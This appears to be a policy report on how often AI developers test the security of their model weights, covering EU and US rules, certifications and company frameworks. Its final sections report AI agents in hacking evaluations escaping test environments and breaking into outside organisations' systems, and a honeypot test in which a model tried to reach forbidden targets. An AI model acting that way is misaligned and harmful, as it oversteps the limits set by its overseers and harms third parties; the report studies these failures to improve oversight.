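In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a candid report can become evidence against the company that commissioned it. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Companies therefore often hire investigators through a law firm after a breach and limit who sees the report, and some may prefer to have no written report.

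A ruling against the bank Capital One showed the limits of this approach. After a breach exposed data on about 100 million people in the United States, the bank's law firm hired Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

The bank had hired Mandiant for similar work before the breach, and the law firm's agreement kept essentially the same services and terms. The bank had classed the original retainer as a business cost rather than a legal one. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have obtained a substantially similar report even without the threat of lawsuits.

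In 2021, a federal court in Washington ordered the law firm Clark Hill to disclose a report on an attack against it. The firm said it had run a separate investigation for business purposes, but the court found little sign of one. The firm had also shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. In Pennsylvania that year, the convenience-store chain Rutter's also had to disclose an investigation report. The contract for that investigation described the work as finding out whether intruders had compromised card data, which the company needed to know with or without a lawsuit.

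Target had more success in 2015, when a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the disputed material from an investigation set up to inform its lawyers, separate from its ordinary investigation into the breach. Other courts don't have to follow these trial-court decisions, but they suggest that a lawyer's name on the contract gives a report little protection from disclosure when the company needs the report anyway.

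All four cases concerned investigations after a breach. A scheduled test of weight security has a more obvious business purpose than those investigations, so a developer should assume that a court could order it to disclose the test report. The judge can limit who may read the report, so it would not necessarily become public. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in its 2010 *Akzo Nobel* ruling that privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and a developer would be unwise to assume that it would treat such communications more generously.

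Trying to preserve privilege can also weaken security. The courts treated wide sharing as evidence of a business purpose, which gives companies a reason to keep reports from the engineers who need them. A company that receives findings only orally will struggle to check repairs or recognise the same flaw a year later. Oral reporting also does little to keep the facts secret, because US privilege protects communications and not the facts they describe. A lawyer could still question an engineer under oath about whether the evaluation account had access to the weights.

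Instead, the testers and engineers can record what happened, why, and how they repaired the problem, in neutral language and without guessing about legal fault. The lawyers can put their advice on liability in a separate document and share it with few people. The technical record may still embarrass the company in court, especially if a critical finding stayed open for months. But if the company repaired W-14 within 17 days and a thief later used another route, the record would be some of its best evidence that it had taken care.

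## What laws, codes and certifications require

Good test records let a company show a regulator what it has done, but laws, codes and contracts determine whether that is enough. Those written for AI are vaguer about testing than the payment card and financial rules. The European Union's code of practice describes the tests in some detail but lets the company set most of the dates. American state laws mostly require a company to write down its security practices and follow them.

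### What the EU Code asks signatories to test

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) and for their physical infrastructure. The category currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU Code) to show that they comply.

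Companies can choose whether to sign the EU Code, but they must obey the Act either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and CSET reports that Meta announced in advance that it would not sign. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that its security is adequate. CSET expects regulators to presume that signatories comply, but the EU Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still decide that a signatory tests too seldom.

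Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that names the attackers its security should stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet this goal, including those in Appendix 4, although a signatory may phase them in as a model becomes more capable. These duties apply during development and after release, and end only when the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

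A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. But each new open model may exempt some older closed models, so a company needs to know which of its models are still covered. If it keeps exempt and covered models in the same store, it still has to protect and test that store.

Appendix 4.5 lists the measures that should assure a company that its security meets the goal. Four of them are tests or reviews.

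| Purpose | Measure | Timing | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the security works | Independent external security review | "Regular" | If internal expertise is inadequate; as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks |
| Check network and physical access, and find gaps | Red-teaming | "Frequent" | As appropriate to mitigate systemic risks |
| Check network software | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems | None given | As appropriate to mitigate systemic risks |
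| Check defences against insiders | Personnel integrity testing | "Periodic" | None given |

The condition on outside reviews is the weakest part of the list because a company decides for itself whether its expertise is adequate, and a team that lacks expertise may not realize it. A large developer with a respected security department could conclude that it never needs an outside review. The red-teaming duty has no such condition, but it also does not require an outside red team.

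The words "as appropriate" give a company less freedom than they seem to. The EU Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what developers of these models accept as best at the time. The Code's introduction says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. If most developers ran one red-team exercise a year, a signatory could cite that to defend its own yearly exercise, but the exercise might not satisfy the Code.

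Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose if they justify the change to the AI Office. For instance, a company that wanted to replace red-teaming with continuous automated attacks would have to explain how those attacks check physical access.

The Code doesn't specify how long a security red-team exercise should last, although it sets numbers for other tasks. It requires a check of who can access the weights at least every six months and an assessment of the company's safety framework every 12 months. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities and calls for at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

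### A six-month deadline for the report, but not for the test

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes its Security Goal, its security measures and how the measures meet the goal. The report should also explain how closely the measures match relevant standards or guidance; the Code's example is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. For its most capable models, the signatory must provide an updated report at least every six months.

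Suppose a developer runs a red-team exercise every January and reports in February and August. The August report would rely on a seven-month-old exercise. The Code doesn't forbid this, but the developer would have to claim that its defences still met the goal despite any changes since January. AISI estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete for an attacker doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have grown to about 2.8 times its January level by August. The AI Office could reasonably ask what the developer had done to check its claim.

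A company can skip the update required every six months if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month from release. Neither exception depends on how the model is protected, so a company could skip the update even after rebuilding its whole access system. A separate rule requires an update if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has materially weakened. That rule would cover a failed red-team exercise, but it may not cover a large change that nobody has tested, because the company would have no bad result to report.

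Signatories must also provide any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The Code requires a company that evaluates a model's capabilities without an independent evaluator to justify that choice. It doesn't require a company to justify skipping an independent security review, so the AI Office may have to ask why.

### What changed between the drafts

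Independent experts drafted the Code in several rounds, with comments from companies, governments and civil society. The first draft left the level of security open and invited comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) was much more specific about who should review security and which attackers it should stop.

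| Subject | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | In line with RAND's SL3 benchmark | A goal that the company defines, covering at least non-state attackers and insiders |
| Outside reviews | "Frequent", by an accredited third party | "Regular", by an independent external party, if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Red-teaming | "Frequent" and "active" | "Frequent", as appropriate |
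| Check of who can access the weights | "On a regular basis" | At least every six months |
| Technical references for assurance | Four NIST controls and part of NIST's testing guide | None |

Neither version sets an interval for outside reviews or red-teaming. The final text no longer requires an outside reviewer in every case, and it drops the link to SL3, which includes continuous penetration testing. It describes non-state attackers in almost the same terms as RAND, so its goal is similar even without the SL3 benchmark. The check on access became stricter and is the only one of these duties to gain a number.

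The second draft also proposed "key performance indicators", or numerical targets. One would have had companies re-run half of their lower-risk model evaluations every six months. The two security targets called for protective measures on every copy of the unreleased weights and every route to them, but neither measured how often anyone tested those measures. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the numerical targets and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

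The drafters probably kept SL3 as the benchmark through the third draft, then replaced it between March and July 2025. The evidence is indirect. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy by the research organisation METR, commits an imaginary developer to at least SL3. METR based the policy mainly on the third draft, but also drew on existing company policies.

### What the Commission can ask for

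The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the price of a large red-team exercise.

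In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A recall would do little about stolen weights because a thief would not comply, but the threat of one could persuade a developer to repair its defences before a theft.

The Commission used its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information, which it dates to 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

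News reports tend to merge the two sets. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives a figure of more than 30 companies and links the new powers to that summer's AI incidents. By Mondaq's account, that figure does not show how many companies had to answer questions about security. The cash.ch article *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and connects the requests to cases where AI models attacked other companies during tests.

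A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so a model's release date affects which duties apply to it.

Each Commission request for information must state its legal basis, the information needed and the deadline, and warn of fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that reports "frequent" red-teaming should be able to supply records of each test's date, scope and results, because a vague answer could count as incomplete.

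If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and etailment reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose. An evaluator with access to the model can find out whether it would help someone attack a network, but not whether a forgotten service account at the company that stores it can open the weight files. To learn that, officials would depend on the company's records, outside reviewers and interviews with staff, which Fortune (2026) says the Commission may hold during investigations.

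Staffing may limit how closely officials can read those records. Fortune reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and they have to cover copyright and model safety as well as security.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

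The law sets no testing schedule, so California can enforce one only if the company has written it into its framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises four penetration tests a year breaks its promise if it runs three, but if it had promised only "regular" tests, one would probably be enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about the cost of the largest test in the earlier example (ten people for three months), so the fine alone might not persuade a company to run that test.

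SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A company could satisfy this with outside evaluations of its models' abilities and say little about outside penetration tests of its network. The company may also redact the published framework to protect its security. Redaction is sensible for details such as the location of the weights, but publishing the date of the last penetration test would hardly help an attacker.

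New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights and review their framework every year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can write one framework for both states, and any testing schedule it commits to there would bind it in both.

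Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy. However, if the company's framework promises only "regular" testing, the auditor can confirm that some testing took place but has no basis for calling it too infrequent. How much the audits improve weight security therefore depends on how precise the framework is and whether the auditor may commission a test attack or only read about earlier ones.

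### Federal efforts

The federal government was closer to regular oversight of weight security in September 2024 than it is now. That month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies that trained the largest models or ran the largest computing clusters to report quarterly. The bureau would have asked who owned and held the weights and which physical and digital measures protected them. It would also have asked for red-teaming results, although red-teaming mostly meant testing what the models could do.

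The proposal would have required quarterly reports but not quarterly tests, so a company could have described the same yearly penetration test in four reports. Officials would still have seen within three months that a planned test had not happened, whereas a yearly review could take up to a year to reveal it. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the bureau never finalized it.

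A second rule, issued in January 2025, restricted exports of AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. It also set security conditions for approved data centres abroad, including controls based on FedRAMP High. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. Neither text is binding, but both show that federal officials considered weight security specific enough to regulate.

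In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of voluntary "overlays", including one for AI developers, that adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI. An overlay can specify values that SP 800-53 leaves to each organisation, such as the interval between penetration tests, but the 2025 concept paper does not propose an interval.

The White House also chose a voluntary approach in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could help protect model weights if the companies agree to let the auditor examine how they secure them. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that later refused would face embarrassment but no fine.

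### What a certificate covers

Customers and investors often ask for a certificate or an auditor's report because they can't read the test records themselves. Three such certificates and reports are common among AI companies.

| Document | What the auditor examines | How often |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether security controls worked throughout a period, against criteria from the American accountants' institute | Usually a period of 3 to 12 months; customers tend to expect a new report every year |
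| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security risks | Full audit every three years, with a smaller audit at least yearly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI, including responsibilities, data and effects on people | Same three-year cycle |

The first is a Type II report, which means the auditor looks for evidence that people used the controls. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check when the company closed their accounts. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on one date.

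A random sample of people who left or changed jobs can easily miss those who kept access they should have lost. If 10 out of 500 kept it, a sample of 25 has only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of them. A thief needs only one such account, and a red team would look for one.

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits don't require companies to test the security of their model weights by simulating an attack. The SOC 2 criteria mention penetration testing as one way for managers to evaluate their controls, but the auditor can accept others. ISO/IEC 27001 requires internal audits at "planned intervals", and companies can leave out individual security controls if they justify the omission. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about governance, including assessments of models' social effects, so a company could earn the certificate without testing its storage servers.

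The company also chooses the scope. A certificate may cover the service that customers use and leave out the research cluster where engineers copy and modify the weights. An auditor may also accept a penetration test that covered only the customer login page. An outsider can learn more by reading the scope statement and asking for the penetration test's target list than by counting certificates.

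These audits have some value for weight protection. They can show that a company closes old accounts, tracks its repairs and keeps logs, and failures in these routines let CISA's red teams stay hidden. A developer that can't pass the audits is unlikely to withstand ten professionals for several months, but passing them is only weak evidence that it would.

HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* says that a newer European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, requires security testing before an AI system's release and expects operators to test again before they deploy it. The standard also encourages the use of independent testers who know AI. HackerOne sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard broadly. It says the tests include attempts to extract sensitive information from a model's answers, which is relevant to one way of obtaining the weights but does not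 test the servers that store them. As with HITRUST's requirement, testing tied to release would also come late for weights.

### Fixed intervals or duties to achieve a result

Regulators could set a maximum interval between tests in these rules, or they could require a result, such as security that stops a named attacker, and let companies choose how to achieve it. The EU Code's drafters made arguments that support both approaches.

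The second draft favours an "outcome-based approach" to the safety measures built around a model, such as filters on its answers, because a fixed list could become outdated or even counterproductive. The same concern applies to test intervals, though the draft does not discuss them in that passage. If a 2024 rule had required a particular scanning method, for example, a company might now have to spend money on a poor tool. The third draft adds that measures should avoid unnecessary proxies, because companies can satisfy a proxy and miss its purpose. The number of tests per year is such a proxy, since four shallow tests would count for more than one thorough test.

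Yet the same drafters saw a problem with open-ended wording. In the second draft, they said they had replaced the "generic 'continuous'" in the risk assessment rules with clearly specified milestones. The third draft also says that developers should clearly understand how to meet each measure. "Frequent" red-teaming seems to fall short of that standard, since one security chief could sincerely read it as monthly and another as yearly. The chairs described the task as balancing clear commitments with flexibility, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

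CSET praises the Code for making companies define acceptable levels of risk in advance, so that they can't relax them when they want to release a model. The same reasoning applies to test dates. A red-team exercise can delay a release, and a company that has promised only to test "as appropriate" can justify waiting until afterwards. Postponing the test unnoticed is harder if the company has published a date for it.

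Common rules also make companies easier to compare. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, likens general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle. She was defending strong duties for model developers in general, but the comparison also suits security testing well. If every developer had to test at least yearly, an official could spot a missed test by comparing two dates. Under the present wording, the official has to argue about what each company's risks required.

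FedRAMP replies that companies treat a minimum as a maximum, an argument that is stronger for automated checks than for attacks by skilled testers. The concern that rules become outdated also applies more to rules that fix testing methods than to rules that fix intervals. A rule requiring red-team exercises at least every 12 months, for example, would let a company test every month and change its methods each time.

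Some supporters of outcome-based rules would go further and rely on liability after harm occurs. In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic asked legislators to move from enforcement before any harm towards deterrence based on outcomes. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for detailed rules. Liability would give companies a financial reason to find the practices that work, and they know their systems better than legislators do.

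That approach suits weight theft poorly, because a regulator would have too few outcomes to judge by. Suppose one developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights each year and another has a 1 per cent chance. After three years, the first has a 73 per cent chance of having had no theft, compared with 97 per cent for the second. If half of all thefts go unnoticed, the chances of having no known theft rise to 86 and 99 per cent. The regulator could hardly tell which developer was more careful, and a penalty after a theft would not recover the weights.

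An outcome-based rule therefore needs evidence of compliance beyond the absence of known thefts. The most direct evidence available is a realistic test attack by a team comparable to the attacker named in the rule. The results go out of date as systems and attackers change, so a rule that relied on such tests would need some limit on their age.

The EU Code specifies the attacker and leaves the method to the company, which addresses most of the objections to rigid rules. It lacks only a maximum age for tests. The drafters may not have to amend the text to add one, because signatories must interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The office could state how old a red-team result may be before testing no longer counts as "frequent", and shorten that limit later if attackers improve faster than expected.

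## What AI developers do and what they disclose

A limit on the age of security tests would help officials only if developers disclosed when they last tested, and few do. Developers promise "periodic" or "regular" tests in their public documents, but rarely give a date, a number of person-days or a result for any test of the defences around model weights.

### What the companies promise

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the protections a model should have once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 with its replacement, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI entries come from the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework and *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains how OpenAI prepared its Astra model for release. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon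 come from their 2025 frameworks, which they may have changed since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek, in China, publish the weights of many of their models.

"Not disclosed" means only that the document does not include this information. A company may test every week without disclosing it.

| Developer | Test | Stated frequency | Who tests | Are weights named? | What the company publishes |
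|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Security red-teaming | "Periodic" | Independent, well-known experts | Yes | Summary of its safeguards report |
| Same | Audit of a sample of controls | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Same |
| Same | Incident exercises | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Review of whether it followed its procedures | About yearly | Third party | No | Not disclosed |
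| OpenAI, 2025 | Security audits | Regular, with no number | Third parties | Not specifically | Description of controls |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Tests of whether a model attacks its surroundings | Not disclosed | OpenAI | No | Results for two models |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Target security levels |
| Meta, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, in general terms | Risk thresholds |
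| xAI, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | As "critical model information" | The attacker it aims to stop |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Security red-teaming | Not disclosed | Third parties "where appropriate" | Yes | Description of its approach |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Description of its approach |
| Mistral | Certification audits | Set by the standards | Outside auditors | Not disclosed | Certificates |
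| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Weights of its main models |

The only numerical interval in the table is for a review of paperwork. Microsoft comes closest to describing the right test, since its red team is supposed to simulate attackers who want to steal weights, but it doesn't say how often the team does this.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND security levels, including SL3 and SL4, for models with particular capabilities. It adopts the goals of those levels but not RAND's benchmark measures. At SL3, those measures include continuous penetration testing and an elite outside red team, so the recommendation of SL3 doesn't establish that Google DeepMind uses either.

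xAI's 2025 framework claims enough security to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is a claim that a large red-team exercise could test, but the framework doesn't mention one.

Several of these companies also pay outsiders who report security flaws. These bug bounties usually cover public websites and services, because companies don't want strangers attacking their training clusters. They can help a company fix flaws that are exploitable from the internet, but they reveal little about who can read the weights from inside.

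Outsiders sometimes find weaknesses in a company's defences without its help. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys that anyone on the internet could open. Wiz did not report any exposed model weights. A routine scan of DeepSeek's public addresses could have found the database.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's 2025 policy has the most detailed security standard in the table. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied them, to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

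To meet the security half of the standard, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. It had to map the likely attacks, match its controls to established guidance, including RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, plan audits, and document how any partner that ran the model would meet the same criteria. Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show all this.

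The tests come under the audit requirement. Anthropic expected its audit plans to include independent checks of its threat assessment, an audit of a sample of controls, and "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by expert red-teamers. The policy is unusually specific about who should test: the experts had to be renowned in the industry and to have done well in competitions. It does not specify how often the tests should take place or how long they should last.

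The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, also had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, but they could have relied on an old test. The word "periodic" allows tests every year or every two years. In the earlier example, a weakness stays open for an average of 578 days with yearly tests and 1,125 days with tests every two years.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers theft by employees who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes the people best placed to steal the weights, which means anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

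Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. But a single employee who copied the weights and posted them on a file-sharing network would give large numbers of people an unguarded model at once. Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, which requires protection against insiders, so meeting its own standard would not have been enough.

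The ASL-3 definition excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A red team that follows it would therefore leave out the attackers for whom RAND designed SL4 and SL5.

In October 2024, before any model needed ASL-3, Anthropic published a list of the controls it planned. It includes outside penetration testers who simulate attacks by insiders and through suppliers, scans of all third-party software, audits of cloud settings, decoy weights, sweeps for listening devices and physical red-teaming. Anthropic called the list non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. It described the scans as "consistent" and the audits and sweeps as "regular", but set no interval for any of them.

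### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Anthropic, if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections could set the pace.

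| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Criteria for the ASL-3 security standard | A promise to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Security audits and independent red-teaming | Expected, with no interval | Not restated |
| Exercises for incidents involving weights | Promised, with no interval | Not restated |
| Approval of safeguards | Renewed at least yearly | Part of approving each Risk Report |
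| Protection against states | ASL-4, still undefined | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries when a model is deployed | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |

Anthropic's written commitment to testing is weaker than it was. The company says its ASL-3 protections will stay at least as strong as before, but the details may change. The policy describes those protections mostly as defences against misuse and adds "a number of noteworthy security controls" without naming them, so a reader can't tell whether they still include independent red-teaming of the weight store.

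The Risk Reports could make up for this. Each must describe the security measures for the models it covers and discuss their effectiveness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has an appendix on weight security. Anthropic also promises to follow the practices in a report or disclose noteworthy departures in a later one. If a report gave the dates of the last and next red-team exercises, Anthropic would have to disclose within about six months if it missed the next one and the lapse was noteworthy.

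Anthropic has made such an admission before. Its first policy required tests of models' dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and lengthened the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The lapse and the change were visible only because the policy specified an interval. The episode also supports the objection that frequent tests become shallow, although Anthropic was describing model evaluations, not simulated attacks on its network.

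In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi doubts that the new arrangement binds Anthropic to anything, because the company promises a good argument for safety and then judges for itself whether the argument is good. Anthropic says in the policy that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for future models. For weight security, the company could address both concerns by leaving the methods open and setting a maximum time between tests.

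Outside review only partly fills the gap. Anthropic's policy requires it when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's independent trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have expertise in evaluating models' dangerous capabilities, but the policy doesn't require any of them to know network security. The yearly procedural review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", so it could check whether Anthropic published its reports on time but not whether a thief could reach the weights.

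Anthropic sets out its current security goals in a separate roadmap. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements against theft and tampering by July 2027. In October 2026, it added physical security at data centres to the list. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether Anthropic meets its goals because parts of the roadmap are redacted.

Anthropic has produced more concrete results in two research projects. In one, it built prototype isolated environments and ran real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it gave little attention to the physical security they would need. In the other, it built a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This is relevant to weight theft because a thief could disguise stolen weights as ordinary outputs.

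Anthropic also reports that it has met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", but this work tested filters against biological weapons. An automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with Anthropic's bug bounties. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. No such comparison exists for attacks on the weight store. Anthropic could run one by giving an automated attacker and a hired red team the same starting account and the same dummy file.

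### OpenAI's conditions for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It then introduced controls that, according to SecurityBrief Asia, included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for model weights. SiliconANGLE reports a particular emphasis on encrypting the weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

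*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirms that the model reached the Critical level and describes the conditions for continuing. OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back its larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for their environment. It restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold.

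OpenAI reports that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and delayed research. But *Path to Astra* doesn't explain what test an environment must pass before a run resumes, who checks the result, or whether a later change to the network requires a new test.

OpenAI organises its safeguards around two dangers: people misusing the model and the model acting without permission. It does not include theft of the weights, which would defeat most of the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, but a thief with the weights could train those refusals away and would face none of OpenAI's account checks or monitors. Encryption and access controls are the defences that matter against a thief, and *Path to Astra* reports no test of either.

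OpenAI's most relevant test used honeypots, which were tempting targets placed near a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't tell how close to zero Astra's true rate is. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent if there were 50 tests, or about 0.3 per cent if there were 1,000. The result also shows only how the model tends to behave, whereas an isolated environment has to hold even when a model tries to escape.

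### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's honeypot test drew on the company's own July 2026 incident, one of several that year in which models took unauthorised actions on the real internet during testing.

| Developer | What the model did | How it reached the outside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In July, agents in a hacking evaluation broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Through an unknown flaw in a sealed test environment |
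| Anthropic | Models broke into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April | A misconfigured outside test environment had internet access |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by AISI | AISI had deliberately given it internet access |
| Meta | A model in development broke into another organisation's system | An outside tester had misconfigured the environment |

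The Meta case comes from a news report on the website of US Representative Lieu's office. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

None of the companies' accounts describes these incidents as a theft of its own weights. A typical test environment doesn't contain the weights. The agent works in an isolated space and exchanges messages with the model, which runs on other servers, so a hole in that space lets the agent act outside it but doesn't by itself give anyone the weight files. Anthropic also maintains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its internal security played no part in the July disclosures, because the environment belonged to someone else and its internet connection had been left open by mistake.

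The incidents are still relevant to security testing because protecting weights also depends on a boundary that people believe to be closed. In Anthropic's case, checking the outgoing connection before each run would have revealed the mistake in minutes. In OpenAI's case, the environment was sealed as intended, but the model found a new flaw that no routine check would have caught. Only a further layer of protection could have stopped the agents. A developer needs both routine checks and additional layers of protection around its weights.

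The earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, another member of Congress. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter argues that nothing suggests Anthropic would have found the incidents by itself. That is hard to prove, but the dates show that another company's accident prompted the search. A developer could make it a standing rule to check for the same fault within days of a serious incident at any competitor.

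Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Its earlier routine had generally been to review a sample of transcripts after the event. If three incidents each appear in only one transcript, a random 1 per cent sample has a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 per cent sample has a 27 per cent chance. Sampling can detect common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, whether the records are transcripts or access logs from a weight store.

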